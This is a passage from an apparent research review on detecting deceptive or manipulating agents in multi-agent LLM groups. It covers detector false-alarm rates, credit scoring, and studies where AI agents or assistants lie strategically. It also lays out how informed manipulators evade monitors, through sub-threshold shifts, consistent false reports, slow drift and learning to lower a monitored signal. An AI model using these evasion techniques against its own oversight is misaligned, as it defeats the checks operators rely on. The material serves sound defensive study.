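Debt is a property of the shared state and doesn't identify who caused it. *Credit*, its counterpart, is a running score of a single participant's reliability. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives selected agents in a debate a scorer that rates the other agents' messages, so no central judge is needed.

The scorer is a small language model trained by *contrastive learning*, which means that it learns from pairs of examples which one should score higher. Feng and Pan recorded debates under three kinds of attack and built more than 100,000 training pairs. Each training example contains the question with a summary of the debate so far, a good response, a bad response and a reference answer. If R is the score, the training minimises

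−log σ(R(good) − R(bad)) − a log σ(R(good) − R(reference)),

where σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1 and a sets the weight of the second term. When the good response scores 2 points above the bad one, the first term is 0.13. When the order is reversed, it is 2.13, so the training pushes the two scores apart. Feng and Pan describe the second term as keeping good responses in line with the facts. As written, though, it rewards the scorer for placing the good response *above* the reference answer.

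The labels depend on whether an answer is right, so the bad responses include honest errors as well as deliberate deception. The scorer therefore learns to recognise poor contributions, whatever their author intended.

During a debate, each protected agent scores all messages in a round, ranks their authors and adds the k lowest to its own blacklist, where k is now a number of agents. It then ignores those agents for the rest of the debate. The blacklist is the only running record. Scores don't carry over between rounds, although each new score takes the summary of the debate into account.

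Feng and Pan tested this with five honest agents and three malicious ones, using six sets of questions and six attacks, three of which were absent from the training data. Their abstract reports detection close to 100% within two rounds, but the detailed results are lower. The scorer classified 85.9–92.1% of agents correctly, wrongly flagging 8–13% of honest agents and missing 9–14% of malicious ones. If the errors were independent, between a third and a half of these groups would lose at least one honest member to a false alarm.

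The defence still improved the answers. Under an attack based on persuasion, accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.90 by the third round. Under AutoInject, which adapts its misleading content to the other agents' responses, it rose from 0.74 to 0.86. Without an attack, accuracy was 0.97–0.98. Scoring made each round only about 5% longer.

This method always flags someone, even when every agent is honest, because it ranks agents against one another and has no minimum score that would let all of them pass. With five honest agents and k = 1, each protected agent blacklists one honest colleague after the first round and may blacklist two more by the end of the third. By the definition used for the other detectors, the method raises a false alarm in 100% of honest groups. The lowest-ranked agent could be C, who misread a line, or B, whose correct objection looks weak next to a confident majority.

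Feng and Pan don't state which k they used and report no test of the defence in an all-honest group. The right k depends on the number of manipulators, which the operator normally doesn't know. Removing three manipulators within two rounds requires k to be at least 2. With k = 2, two rounds remove four agents, at least one of them honest, unless an agent ranks at the bottom in both rounds. A fixed minimum score would avoid automatically accusing the lowest-scoring agents, but the operator would have to calibrate it on honest debates.

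### Credit learned from outcomes

Credit can also depend on results rather than on how messages read. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a score between 0 and 1, for example starting at 0.5. After each question, the system updates agent i's score c by

c_new = c_old × (1 + η × contribution of i × r),

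where η is a learning rate and r rates the group's answer from −1 (misleading) to 1 (good). Agents that contributed most to a bad answer lose most. The system doesn't exclude anyone but gives agents with higher credit more weight in the final answer, so a wrongly accused agent can recover.

If the agents don't talk to one another, an agent's contribution can be its *Shapley value*, the average change in r when its answer is added, taken over every possible order of adding the agents' answers. If they do talk, removing one agent would change what the others say, so a language model estimates the contributions from the record instead.

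In the main experiments, three of the five agents had instructions to insert subtle errors. Adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised accuracy by 5 to 51 percentage points in most combinations of model, task and group structure, but lowered it by 7 points in one. On mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy with the scores stayed at around 31% with one to four adversaries among the five agents, while methods without the scores never exceeded 24%.

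However, a simple majority vote beat the credibility scores on school mathematics, even though most agents were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion, so they were not very persistent.

The scores also depend on a reliable judge. When a weaker model replaced GPT-4o mini as judge, the accuracy of the best group on school mathematics fell by 54%. On programming tasks, GPT-4o mini misjudged answers, and credibility scoring gave no clear benefit. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to fix this might do better by solving the task itself. Outcome-based credit makes the most sense where the truth is easy to check later, for instance when somebody opens the warehouse.

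### When old scores should fade

The update by Ebrahimi and colleagues has no term for the passage of time. Because it only multiplies the score, the order of good and bad rounds makes no difference as long as the score stays below 1. Suppose each good outcome raises E's score by 10% and each bad one lowers it by 10%. After seven honest rounds, E's score has risen from 0.5 to 0.97. It then takes seven bad outcomes to bring the score below a newcomer's 0.5, and for most of that time E's lies carry extra weight.

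The experiments show that credit can expose someone who always lies. They didn't test whether it protects against a participant who is reliable until lying is worthwhile, since their adversaries had hostile instructions from the first question.

A common remedy is to let old evidence fade:

C_t = λC_(t−1) + (1 − λ)g_t,

where g_t is 1 for a sound contribution and 0 for a bad one. With λ = 0.8, a perfect score falls below 0.5 after four bad rounds, however long the good history was. But a score of zero also climbs back above 0.5 after four good rounds, so fading shortens a manipulator's punishment as much as its protection. The operator could make credit rise more slowly than it falls. If λ is 0.95 after good contributions, the recovery takes 14 rounds, but an honest participant who has had a bad spell must wait just as long. In groups that strangers can join, a participant with a ruined score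 can avoid the wait by returning under a new name.

A system can separate the two problems by using credit to weigh opinions and a CUSUM to raise alarms. A CUSUM of one participant's residuals can't go below zero, so years of honest work don't delay an alarm. E would trigger the alarm after five rounds at 0.5, whether it had just joined or had always been reliable.

The passage of time is a poor reason to reduce debt. A dispute about yesterday's crate count stops mattering when no current claim depends on the count, and a dependency graph like that of He and colleagues could show whether any does. If later conclusions rest on the count, an old dispute is more serious than a new one because, as Celik and Al-Hashimi point out, each further step makes an error more damaging and its origin harder to reconstruct.

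A betrayal may also be a single message. E could answer ninety minor questions honestly and lie only about the shipment that matters, and a running total of inconsistencies would rise too late to catch it. A decision gate can stop such a lie if it requires the same evidence for a claim no matter who makes it, because E's past record then can't replace the missing page of the log.

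## How detectors are tested and how often they accuse the innocent

To choose a sensible threshold, an operator needs to know how often honest groups exceed it. Many published tests don't show this because they focus on catching manipulators and include few or no honest groups.

### What a sound test needs

A test needs manipulated cases in which the experimenter knows the culprit. Experimenters usually create them by instructing an agent to lie, but a detector may then learn to recognise the instruction, as the collusion probes did. The honest cases need checking too, so that experimenters don't mistake false alarms for real detections. *MalTool* (2026), which studies malicious tools for AI agents, reports that two scanners flagged 30% to over 50% of benign real-world tools in most categories. Two authors then inspected 200 flagged tools by hand and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

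The honest cases should also be as difficult as the manipulated ones. If the warehouse group gets a torn delivery log when E lies and a complete one when E is honest, a detector can score well just by recognising torn logs. The cleanest control keeps the task and the agents the same and changes only E's goal, much as Yan and colleagues did by running each story with and without a liar.

A test should include honest cases that resemble manipulation, such as a participant who is confidently wrong or a lone dissenter who is right. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests software for finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers, included three such "behavioural twins" among nine benign cases. The detector flagged none of the nine, but a detector with a 28% false-alarm rate would also flag none of nine independent cases about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate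 is below 1% takes about 300 independent honest cases without an alarm.

An earlier version of that software had flagged one of the nine cases, so according to the paper it is no longer a fair test. Researchers should also choose the threshold using separate cases and keep it fixed during the test. If they try 15 thresholds on the test cases and report the best result, that result is partly luck. The test should include types of attack absent from training, as Feng and Pan's did, because a real manipulator can invent a new one.

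### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but an operator uses only one, usually chosen to keep false alarms low. Suppose the scores of honest and manipulated groups follow normal curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.95. At the threshold that flags 1% of honest groups, the detector catches half of the manipulated ones.

Now suppose that 5% of honest groups contain a correct dissenter and score higher than every manipulated group, while the other 95% score lower than every manipulated group. The AUROC is again 0.95. But any threshold that catches even one manipulated group also flags every honest group with a correct dissenter. A useful report therefore gives the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, as Mohsin and Rahman's does.

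AUROC also doesn't depend on how common manipulation is, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and 1 session in 100 contains manipulation. Among 10,000 sessions, it raises 90 correct alarms in the 100 manipulated sessions and 495 false ones in the 9,900 honest sessions, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Catching all 100 manipulated sessions would raise this share to just 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 48%.

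Repeated checks make false accusations more likely. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and the operator checks five participants in each of ten rounds, an honest session goes through 50 checks. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, assuming the checks are independent. If 1% of sessions contain a manipulator, even a detector that never missed one would be right in only about 2.5% of the sessions it flagged. Keeping the false-alarm rate for the whole session at 5% requires a rate of about 0.1% per check.

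Real checks are rarely independent. If B has an unusual way of writing, the detector may flag B repeatedly. Fewer sessions then contain a false alarm than if the checks were independent, but the same honest participant gets most of the false alarms.

### A trivia team with a lying assistant

One of the few tests with human participants uses records from *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), in which 25 teams of three students played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the AI's answer, discussed the question and divided points among themselves and the AI according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and then learned the correct answer.

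The AI had a fixed accuracy of 75% for ten rounds and then worked against the team for the next 15. It used a model of how the students' trust changed to decide when a lie would do the most damage. When it lied, it agreed with the student who had been most accurate so far, if that student was wrong in that round. The students learned to distrust the AI, but only after it had done significant harm.

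*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested whether a language model could notice a malicious AI sooner. The model received the chat, everyone's answers and the division of points, but not the questions. It classified the AI as malicious or helpful from ten rounds, five rounds or a single round.

| Rounds seen | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
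| 10 | o3 | 82.0% correct |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% correct |
| 10 | GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% correct |
| 10 | GPT-4o | 51.2% correct (guessing gives 50%) |
| 5 | o3 | 82.4% correct |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | 79.4% correct |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, further trained on 50 examples | 82.6% correct |
| 1 | GPT-4.1-mini, further trained on 50 examples | 100% detection rate, 17.8% false-alarm rate |

Without the extra training, every model called every single round helpful. Such a detector has no false alarms and is useless.

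The tests with ten and five rounds used equal numbers of helpful and malicious samples and reported only accuracy. An accuracy of 82% means the false-alarm rate and the share of missed attacks add up to 36%, so the false-alarm rate could be anything from 0 to 36%. The ten-round test had only 50 samples, so its accuracy has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

The detector counts the rounds it has flagged and calls the AI malicious when the count exceeds n. Accuracy peaked at about 78% with n = 3. Musaffar and colleagues found this threshold by trying n from 1 to 15 on the test results, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on a new set of teams.

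The flag count never goes down, so an honest AI is more likely to be falsely accused in a longer session. If each honest round independently had a 17.8% chance of being flagged, an honest AI would collect more than three flags in about 9% of ten-round sessions and 67% of 25-round sessions. A CUSUM would avoid this because rounds without flags lower its total.

It is also unclear what the single-round detector learned. The paper says in one place that the detector doesn't see the correct answers, but elsewhere lists them among its inputs, and the published instructions to the model include them. If the detector did see them, simply flagging every wrong answer would do about as well. The AI attacked in 260 of the 375 later rounds. If it answered wrongly in all of those and correctly in the other later rounds, this rule would catch all 260 attacks and falsely flag about 62 of the 365 rounds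 without an attack. Those 62 would all be honest mistakes from the first ten rounds. That is a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, almost exactly the reported result. The abstract says that simple heuristics don't easily identify the behaviour, but this one apparently would, though only for an operator who knows the correct answers.

The study also lacks an important control, because no team played the later rounds with an honest AI. In the tests with ten and five rounds, every helpful sample comes from the first ten rounds and every malicious one from the last 15, when the students had more reason to distrust the AI. A detector could have relied partly on signs of the students' suspicion. Removing the division of points and the difficulty of the questions made o3 less accurate but the other models more accurate, so this test doesn't show whether that happened. An honest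 AI that was bad at trivia would have been the most informative control, since it would have shown whether the detector recognises malice or just wrong answers.

### Agents told to hide their intent

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, studied malicious agents that stay polite, fluent and in role. Their manipulators used four methods:

- pushing a defensible but inferior solution
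- gradually changing the question the group was working on
- presenting invented facts as common knowledge
- delaying the work with needless detail and checks.

Each group used one of three communication structures. In the centralised one, a coordinator divides the task among solvers and a validator checks the result. In the decentralised one, equal peers discuss the task and vote. In the layered one, an analyst passes parts of the task down to specialised solvers, and a validator at the bottom combines and checks their work.

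On programming tasks, changing the question reduced accuracy most in decentralised groups, from 84% to 51%, compared with 72% to 56% in centralised groups and 76% to 62% in layered ones. Delay hardly affected accuracy, but on a set of general-knowledge questions it made decentralised groups use 68% more tokens.

The detector, AgentXposed, tracks changes in an agent's apparent personality. A language model rates the agent from 1 to 10 on the six dimensions of HEXACO, a personality model from psychology that includes honesty and humility, and updates the ratings as the agent works. The signal is the average absolute difference between the agent's first and current ratings across the six dimensions. When the signal exceeds 1, the detector questions the agent, adapting each question to the previous answers, with an approach modelled on a police interrogation method. It then identifies the manipulator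 from how far the ratings have moved.

Each cell below gives the detection rate and then the precision, which is the share of accusations that were right.

| Manipulator's method | Centralised | Decentralised | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior solution | 75.0% / 81.1% | 73.8% / 81.9% | 77.5% / 83.8% |
| Changed question | 68.8% / 77.5% | 66.3% / 77.9% | 70.0% / 78.9% |
| Invented facts | 66.3% / 76.8% | 67.5% / 78.3% | 67.5% / 79.4% |
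| Delay | 60.0% / 75.0% | 56.3% / 76.3% | 63.8% / 78.5% |

Agents that didn't try to hide were easier to find, with detection rates of up to 95%. Two other personality schemes did worse than HEXACO, but that comparison doesn't show whether personality ratings work better than asking a model who is manipulating the group.

Xie and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but their figures allow a partial reconstruction. Every cell in the table is consistent with a test of 80 malicious agents in which the detector also accused 12 to 16 honest ones. If each malicious agent worked with three honest ones, the detector falsely accused 5–7% of honest agents. If the same rates held but only 1 in 100 groups of four contained a malicious agent, 2–4% of accusations would be correct. The precision of around 80% therefore depends on every test group containing a malicious agent, and they describe no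 detection test on groups without one.

Other papers also report measures that don't give the false-alarm rate. *When Agents Go Rogue* reports an F1 score of 0.92–0.97 for its activation-based detector. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it also depends on how common manipulators are in the test. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a model tries to name the two mafia members in transcripts of the party game Mafia. The paper reports how often the model gets at least one right and how often it gets both. Neither figure shows how often the model would accuse somebody in a game without any mafia.

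### Who gets falsely accused

Honest participants with private information are at particular risk of false alarms. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) found this in *WOLF*, when language models played the party game Werewolf. Two werewolves hide among six honest players. One honest player, the Seer, secretly learns another player's role each night, and a second, the Doctor, chooses somebody to protect. After each statement, the other players judged whether it was deceptive.

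| Role | Average share of observers who called a statement deceptive |
|---|---|
| Werewolf | 60.1% |
| Seer | 61.8% |
| Doctor | 60.5% |
| Ordinary villager | 49.8% |

The Seer looked as deceptive as the werewolves, even though it knew more than any other honest player. Revealing what it knew seems to have helped, as average suspicion of the Seer fell from 57.2% to 48.5% afterwards.

These numbers are rough. The players described 69.4% of their own statements as deceptive, including most of the Seer's, so some judgements that were wrong about a player's side were right about the statement. The number of statements is also inconsistent within the paper, at 7,320 in the abstract and 324 in the detailed results.

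The Doctor's results suggest that honest participants may look more suspicious when their part of the task is hard. The Doctor has to guess whom the werewolves will attack, and the other players found it more suspicious when its protection failed (62.1%) than when it succeeded (54.3%). Searches found no study that deliberately gave honest participants parts of different difficulty and compared how often a detector accused each one.

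Weaker models can set off a detector even when none of them is manipulating the others. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could settle on a single number that one of them had initially proposed. No agent gained anything from one number over another. In 600 runs without a manipulator, groups of the larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached a valid agreement 67.4% of the time, while groups of the smaller Qwen3-8B did so only 15.8% of the time. A detector that treated failure to reach a valid agreement as a sign of manipulation would therefore falsely accuse about 33% of the Qwen3-14B groups and 84% of the Qwen3-8B groups.

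Large groups would also be at a disadvantage, because valid agreement fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Instructions warning that malicious agents might be present lowered agreement among honest Qwen3-14B agents from 75.4% to 59.1%, so an operator who adds such a warning after setting the threshold will get more false alarms.

Searches found no study that reports how often detectors falsely accuse honest participants who disagree with the majority and are right. The evidence is only indirect. The formulas in *The Value of Variance* can't separate these participants from manipulators, and SentinelNet's ranking could put honest dissenters at the bottom.

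Manipulators can also get the dissenter accused. *GroupGuard* (2026) describes an attack called targeted suppression, in which several malicious agents keep questioning one honest participant's credibility, whether or not that participant is right. Accusations of this kind influence language models. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 40 models 1,224 messages from Werewolf games in which one player suspected or accused another. The models rated how their beliefs changed, from −3 (towards honest) to +3 (towards werewolf).

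A direct accusation shifted the model's view of the accused by 0.98 when the accuser was honest and by 0.74 when the accuser was on the werewolves' side. It also made the accuser look more honest. If the model already trusted the accuser, the shift was nearly the same for honest and dishonest accusers (0.94 and 0.96). Accusations from werewolves the model already distrusted had less effect on models with at least 30 billion parameters, but E would normally try to earn trust first. An operator who treats other participants' accusations as evidence therefore gives E an easy way to have B removed.

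A single false-alarm rate can hide which honest participants a detector accuses. Suppose one honest participant in twenty is a correct dissenter. A detector that accuses all of these dissenters and no other honest participant has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Researchers should therefore report the rate separately for dissenters, for participants with private information, for each model and for each part of the task.

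### Choosing a response

Whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what the operator does after an alarm. An alarm is worth acting on when

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the probability that the alarm is right, H is the harm that the response would avoid, and C is the cost of responding when the participant is honest. This is the same as requiring p to exceed C / (C + H).

Suppose an alarm about E has a 15% chance of being right, as calculated earlier, and sending a truck to the wrong warehouse would lose the group 20 units. Repeating the round uses 1 unit and, if E is lying, prevents half of that loss. The expected benefit is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units and the expected loss is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the operator should repeat the round. Expelling E would prevent the whole loss if E is lying, but would lose the group 10 units if E is honest and has the only copy of the last page. The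 expected benefit is 0.15 × 20 = 3 units and the expected loss is 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, so the operator should not expel E. Expulsion is worthwhile only when the chance that E is lying exceeds one in three.

The same detector can therefore have a low threshold for repeating a round and a high one for expelling an agent. H should include only harm that the response prevents. Expelling E after the others have adopted its lie may prevent little harm, since honest agents can keep repeating it.

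A mild response can also provide the evidence needed for a drastic one. The operator could ask E for the page that supports its claim. Suppose honest participants can produce such a page 90% of the time and manipulators 20% of the time. If E can't produce it, the probability of manipulation rises from 15% to about 59%, and expulsion becomes worthwhile. If E does produce it, the probability falls below 4%. Yan and colleagues similarly recommend checking where evidence came from and separating first-hand accounts from repeated ones, instead of relying on consensus. The request works less well for an expert whose judgement is sound but hard to document, because failing to produce a page is then only weak evidence of manipulation.

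Experiments give reason to be cautious about removing flagged agents. Xie and colleagues compared removing a flagged agent with reminding it of its role and the group's task. Removal worked better on knowledge and arithmetic questions, raising accuracy by around ten percentage points in several settings. On programming tasks, removal lowered accuracy in all three group structures, while reminders raised it by 2–4 points. They suggest that the programming groups needed the extra agent even though it was malicious. *When Agents Go Rogue* reports that groups completed 97% of their tasks when its system corrected the activations of flagged agents, compared with 83% for methods that isolate them. The difference may come partly from better detection, since the methods also detect manipulators differently.

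Even a message to the suspected agent can do damage if it sounds like an accusation. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 recent models tasks with correct, verified work and then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents had records supporting the work but couldn't reach the facts that would have settled the dispute. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. Stronger models often damaged the work after finding the evidence that supported it. Accusations made in the voice of someone with authority caused more harm than those that used any other kind of pressure.

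These accusations didn't come from a manipulation detector, but if an operator passed on a detector's alarm, it would look much the same to an honest agent. If the operator tells B that its report looks manipulated, B may withdraw the only true statement in the channel. Neutrally asking B to attach the relevant page seems safer.

Mao and colleagues also tested protections on two of the models. Without any, the models damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. This fell to 13.2% when the agents had to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, and to 10.8% when the software blocked irreversible actions if the agent seemed to be accepting blame without evidence or ignoring the evidence it had. Every accusation in these tests was false, so the results don't show how often these protections would keep a manipulator's work in place after a justified complaint.

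## Manipulators who know the detector

A manipulator who learns how a detector works can reduce its detection rate to zero, though the rate of false alarms about honest participants stays the same. If E knows that the detector raises an alarm only when the score is above 0.8, E can choose messages that keep the score at 0.79. The detector then no longer exposes E but still limits what E can say, so it is more useful to measure how much harm E can do without raising an alarm.

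In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) tested attacks on a room-sized plant that purifies water. They faked the readings of an acidity sensor and took over the pump that adds acid, and a detector that keeps a running total caught every attack they tried. A conventional test would have stopped at this 100% detection rate. They then assumed an attacker who knows the detector's predictions, test and threshold, and who designs a new attack whenever the threshold changes. The detection rate against this attacker is 0% at every threshold by definition, so it can't be used to compare detectors. Urbina and colleagues instead compared how much damage undetected attacks could still do.

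Research on language models in 2025 and 2026 similarly found that defences that had stopped most attacks in their original tests often failed once attackers adapted to them. The detection rates in the earlier sections were mostly measured against manipulators who did not take the detector into account, and would probably be lower against those who did.

### False reports that fit together

The classical result on undetectable lies comes from power grids. A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so it estimates the missing quantities from meter readings and checks how well the readings fit the estimate. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, the full version of a paper from 2009, showed how false readings can pass this check. They write the readings as

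z = Hx + e,

where z lists the m readings, x lists the n unknown quantities and e is the honest measurement error. The matrix H gives the readings that perfect meters would show for any x. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. Its signal is ‖z − Hx̂‖, the square root of the sum of the squared residuals, and it raises an alarm when this exceeds a threshold τ.

Now suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of errors. The new readings are H(x + c) + e, which is exactly what honest meters would report if the true state were x + c. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual is

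(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

the same as before. The error c can be as large as the attacker likes.

Suppose three participants count the same stack of 10 crates and make no honest mistakes. H is then a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average of their counts.

| Reports | Estimate | Residuals | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 16 | 12 | −2, −2, 4 | 4.9 |
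| 10, 16, 16 | 14 | −4, 2, 2 | 4.9 |
| 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

If one of three reports is false, it stands out. If two are false, the correct one has the largest residual, and if all three are false and match, there is no disagreement to detect. *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2013) shows that an attacker can use the second case to make a power grid's control centre discard readings from correct meters. The attacker needs to control about half as many meters as a hidden attack requires.

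An attacker can also shift the estimate while staying below the threshold. If τ is 2, someone who controls one of the three counts can shift it by at most 0.8 crates without an alarm, someone who controls two can shift it by at most 1.6, and someone who controls all three can shift it by any amount. Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for grids. The undetected error has a fixed maximum if the attacker's meters can't produce any change of the form Hc, and no maximum if they can.

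Anyone who controls more than m − n meters can always produce such a change. For three counts of one stack, that means controlling all three. In a large grid, far fewer can be enough, because each meter's reading depends on only a few of the unknown quantities. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker in most cases needed to control only ten to give one quantity a false value of their choice.

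The attacker must also know H, which Liu and colleagues point out is hard because a grid's layout changes often and companies guard the information. E has an easier task in the warehouse because it can read the channel and see what a consistent lie would look like. It also doesn't need to control the other participants if it can persuade them, since honest agents who repeat its claim will produce matching reports.

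### Protecting some of the reports

A lower threshold would not help against matching reports, since their residuals are zero. Protection has to come from reports that the manipulator doesn't control. According to Kim and colleagues, a hidden attack is possible exactly when the meters outside the attacker's control are too few to determine the state of the grid. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010) found that operators can detect these attacks if and only if they protect a set of basic measurements. It also considers measuring some of the unknown quantities independently.

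For the stack of crates, one protected count is enough to reveal a conflict. If the other two participants lie and report 16, the protected count of 10 will disagree with them. But the operator must remember which count is protected, because a rule that discards the report with the largest residual would remove that count and keep the two false ones.

Each important quantity needs its own protection, because a trustworthy count of the north warehouse doesn't expose a false count of the south one. If protecting everything costs too much, the operator can protect only the quantities that decisions depend on. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (2013) describes methods for finding the cheapest set of meters to secure in order to protect chosen quantities.

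Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015) object in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation* that much of this work assumes operators can protect some meters completely. In their model, whether an attacker can compromise a meter depends on how much the defender spends on it. The same objection applies to a sealed delivery log, which is only as reliable as the people and software that maintain it. Yang and colleagues include attackers who control the shared infrastructure, such as the store of the group's records or the service that collects data about the agents. Such an attacker could falsify the detector's inputs and wouldn't need to avoid an alarm.

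### How much a running total lets through

A manipulator can also stay undetected by moving slowly. The cumulative-sum rule limits how far this can go. With an allowance of k per round, the total after T rounds is at least as large as the sum of all residuals minus kT, because the floor at zero can only raise it. If there was no alarm, the total is also no larger than the threshold h, so

sum of the residuals ≤ h + kT.

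Suppose E reports the number of crates in each round, the true number stays constant, and the detector predicts each report from the previous one. With k = 2 and h = 6, E can exaggerate by 8 crates in the first round and by 2 more in each later round. After 20 rounds, its count is 46 crates too high. A detector that judges each round separately, with an alarm above 8, would let the error grow to 160 crates in the same 20 rounds. If the running total raises no alarm for 20 rounds, the operator knows that the error is at most 46 crates, whether or not E is honest.

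Urbina and colleagues derive the same pattern of one jump followed by steps the size of the allowance. For systems with linear dynamics and random noise, *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) derives an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm. The paper uses this bound to measure the advantage of a running total over a test of one measurement at a time.

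The bound depends heavily on where the prediction comes from. If the operator compares E's reports with an independent count instead of E's previous report, each residual contains E's whole error, not just the latest step. The same k and h then allow an error of at most 8 crates at any moment and 2.3 on average over the 20 rounds. If honest counts vary a lot, the operator needs a larger allowance to avoid false alarms, which lets E make larger errors without being detected.

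Urbina and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on a water tank. The attacker reported a level that rose more slowly than the real one, so that the controller would close the inlet too late. The tank would overflow if the real level rose 0.3 metres above the reported one. Tests that judged each reading separately could prevent an overflow only with very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. The running-total test prevented an overflow at a threshold that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

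They recommend plotting, for each threshold, the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time and the average time between false alarms. An operator of AI agents could similarly report how many honest sessions pass between false alarms and how often a fully informed attacker makes the group decide wrongly without triggering an alarm. The false alarm figure should come from real use and the attack figure from simulations, because operators can't safely attack a system that people rely on. The ordinary detection rate is still worth reporting, since not every manipulator will know the detector.

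These worst-case figures apply only if somebody responds to every alarm. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) warns that an attacker who raises alarms only as often as false alarms normally occur can cause arbitrarily large deviations, unless the operator adds other checks. An operator who dismisses an occasional alarm as false could therefore miss a shift of any size by E.

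Groups that exchange text face a further difficulty, because an inconsistency score of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of harm, whereas a residual of two crates is an error of two crates. E's two true statements about the truck can change the group's answer without contradicting anything. When a group is almost evenly split between two options, a tiny shift can also decide the outcome. In *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, a position paper about teams of drones and other autonomous systems, Imani and Lan (2026) argue, without reporting experiments, that adversaries will time small, plausible distortions for such moments, for example when agents hand over tasks or change plans.

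An operator of such a group can still test for the worst case by experiment, but the result will underestimate the damage if there is a more damaging attack than those tested. Mathematical bounds can overestimate it. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of such measures, says that one bound on the damage may be loose, so the real maximum may be smaller.

### When training lowers the signal

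An agent can also learn to avoid a detector without knowing that it exists. Training that rewards a low signal strengthens any behaviour that keeps the signal low. The reward for agreement in *The Value of Variance* has this weakness, because an agent can earn it by giving up a justified objection.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 practice sessions contain manipulation, and the detector raises an alarm in 80 of them. After training, it raises only 20 correct alarms. Manipulation may have fallen to 25 sessions, with the detector still catching 80% of it, or 100 sessions may still contain manipulation, with the detector now catching only 20%. Operators should take the second explanation seriously, because research since 2025 has found that models optimised against a monitor can learn to keep misbehaving in ways that the monitor misses.

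Keeping the signal out of the training reward is an obvious precaution, but the signal can still influence training indirectly. If an alarm restarts a practice session and the agents lose the reward for finishing it, they still learn to avoid alarms. Selection has a similar effect without any training. An operator who tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the one with the fewest alarms may have picked the one that hides manipulation best.

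The operator could also reserve a second signal that never affects training, selection or the response to an alarm. If the first signal falls and the second doesn't, the agents have probably learned to lower the first without manipulating less. If both fall, manipulation may have declined, or both signals may miss the new behaviour. Checking a random sample of sessions against the truth would show which.

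### Random audits and second signals

Random audits have an advantage over every signal discussed so far, because a manipulator can't plan around the checks if it doesn't know which claims the operator will choose. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being checked. If E makes 20 false claims, the operator has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of checking at least one. If E lies only once, about the shipment, the chance is 5%. A single lie would then be worth the risk to E unless the penalty for getting caught is more than 19 times the gain from the lie. An operator should therefore always check the few claims that decide the outcome and audit the rest at random.

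Audits also measure what the detector misses. If the operator fully checks 300 randomly chosen sessions that raised no alarm and finds no manipulation, the rate of undetected manipulation in such sessions is probably below 1%. Audits work only if the auditor can find out what is true. An auditor can count the crates in a warehouse, but may not be able to check a forecast or a strategic judgement in time.

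Another common recommendation is to use independent evidence, and the result from power grids strongly supports it. But it is hard to establish that evidence is independent. Yang and colleagues point out that messages which look harmless one by one can still coordinate agents, so reading the messages can't prove that their authors are independent. Adding more agents therefore helps only if the manipulators don't control too many of them. Classical guarantees for reaching agreement despite malicious members require that these make up less than a third of the group, so three out of seven is too many.

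Combining several signals helps if each can catch manipulation that the others miss. Without manipulation, residuals scatter in both directions, while a manipulator who pushes steadily in one direction produces residuals with the same sign. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) therefore supplements an existing detector with a test of whether the residuals look random. The attacker's best strategy against both is to push as hard as the existing detector allows whenever possible, and to make the remaining residuals slightly negative.

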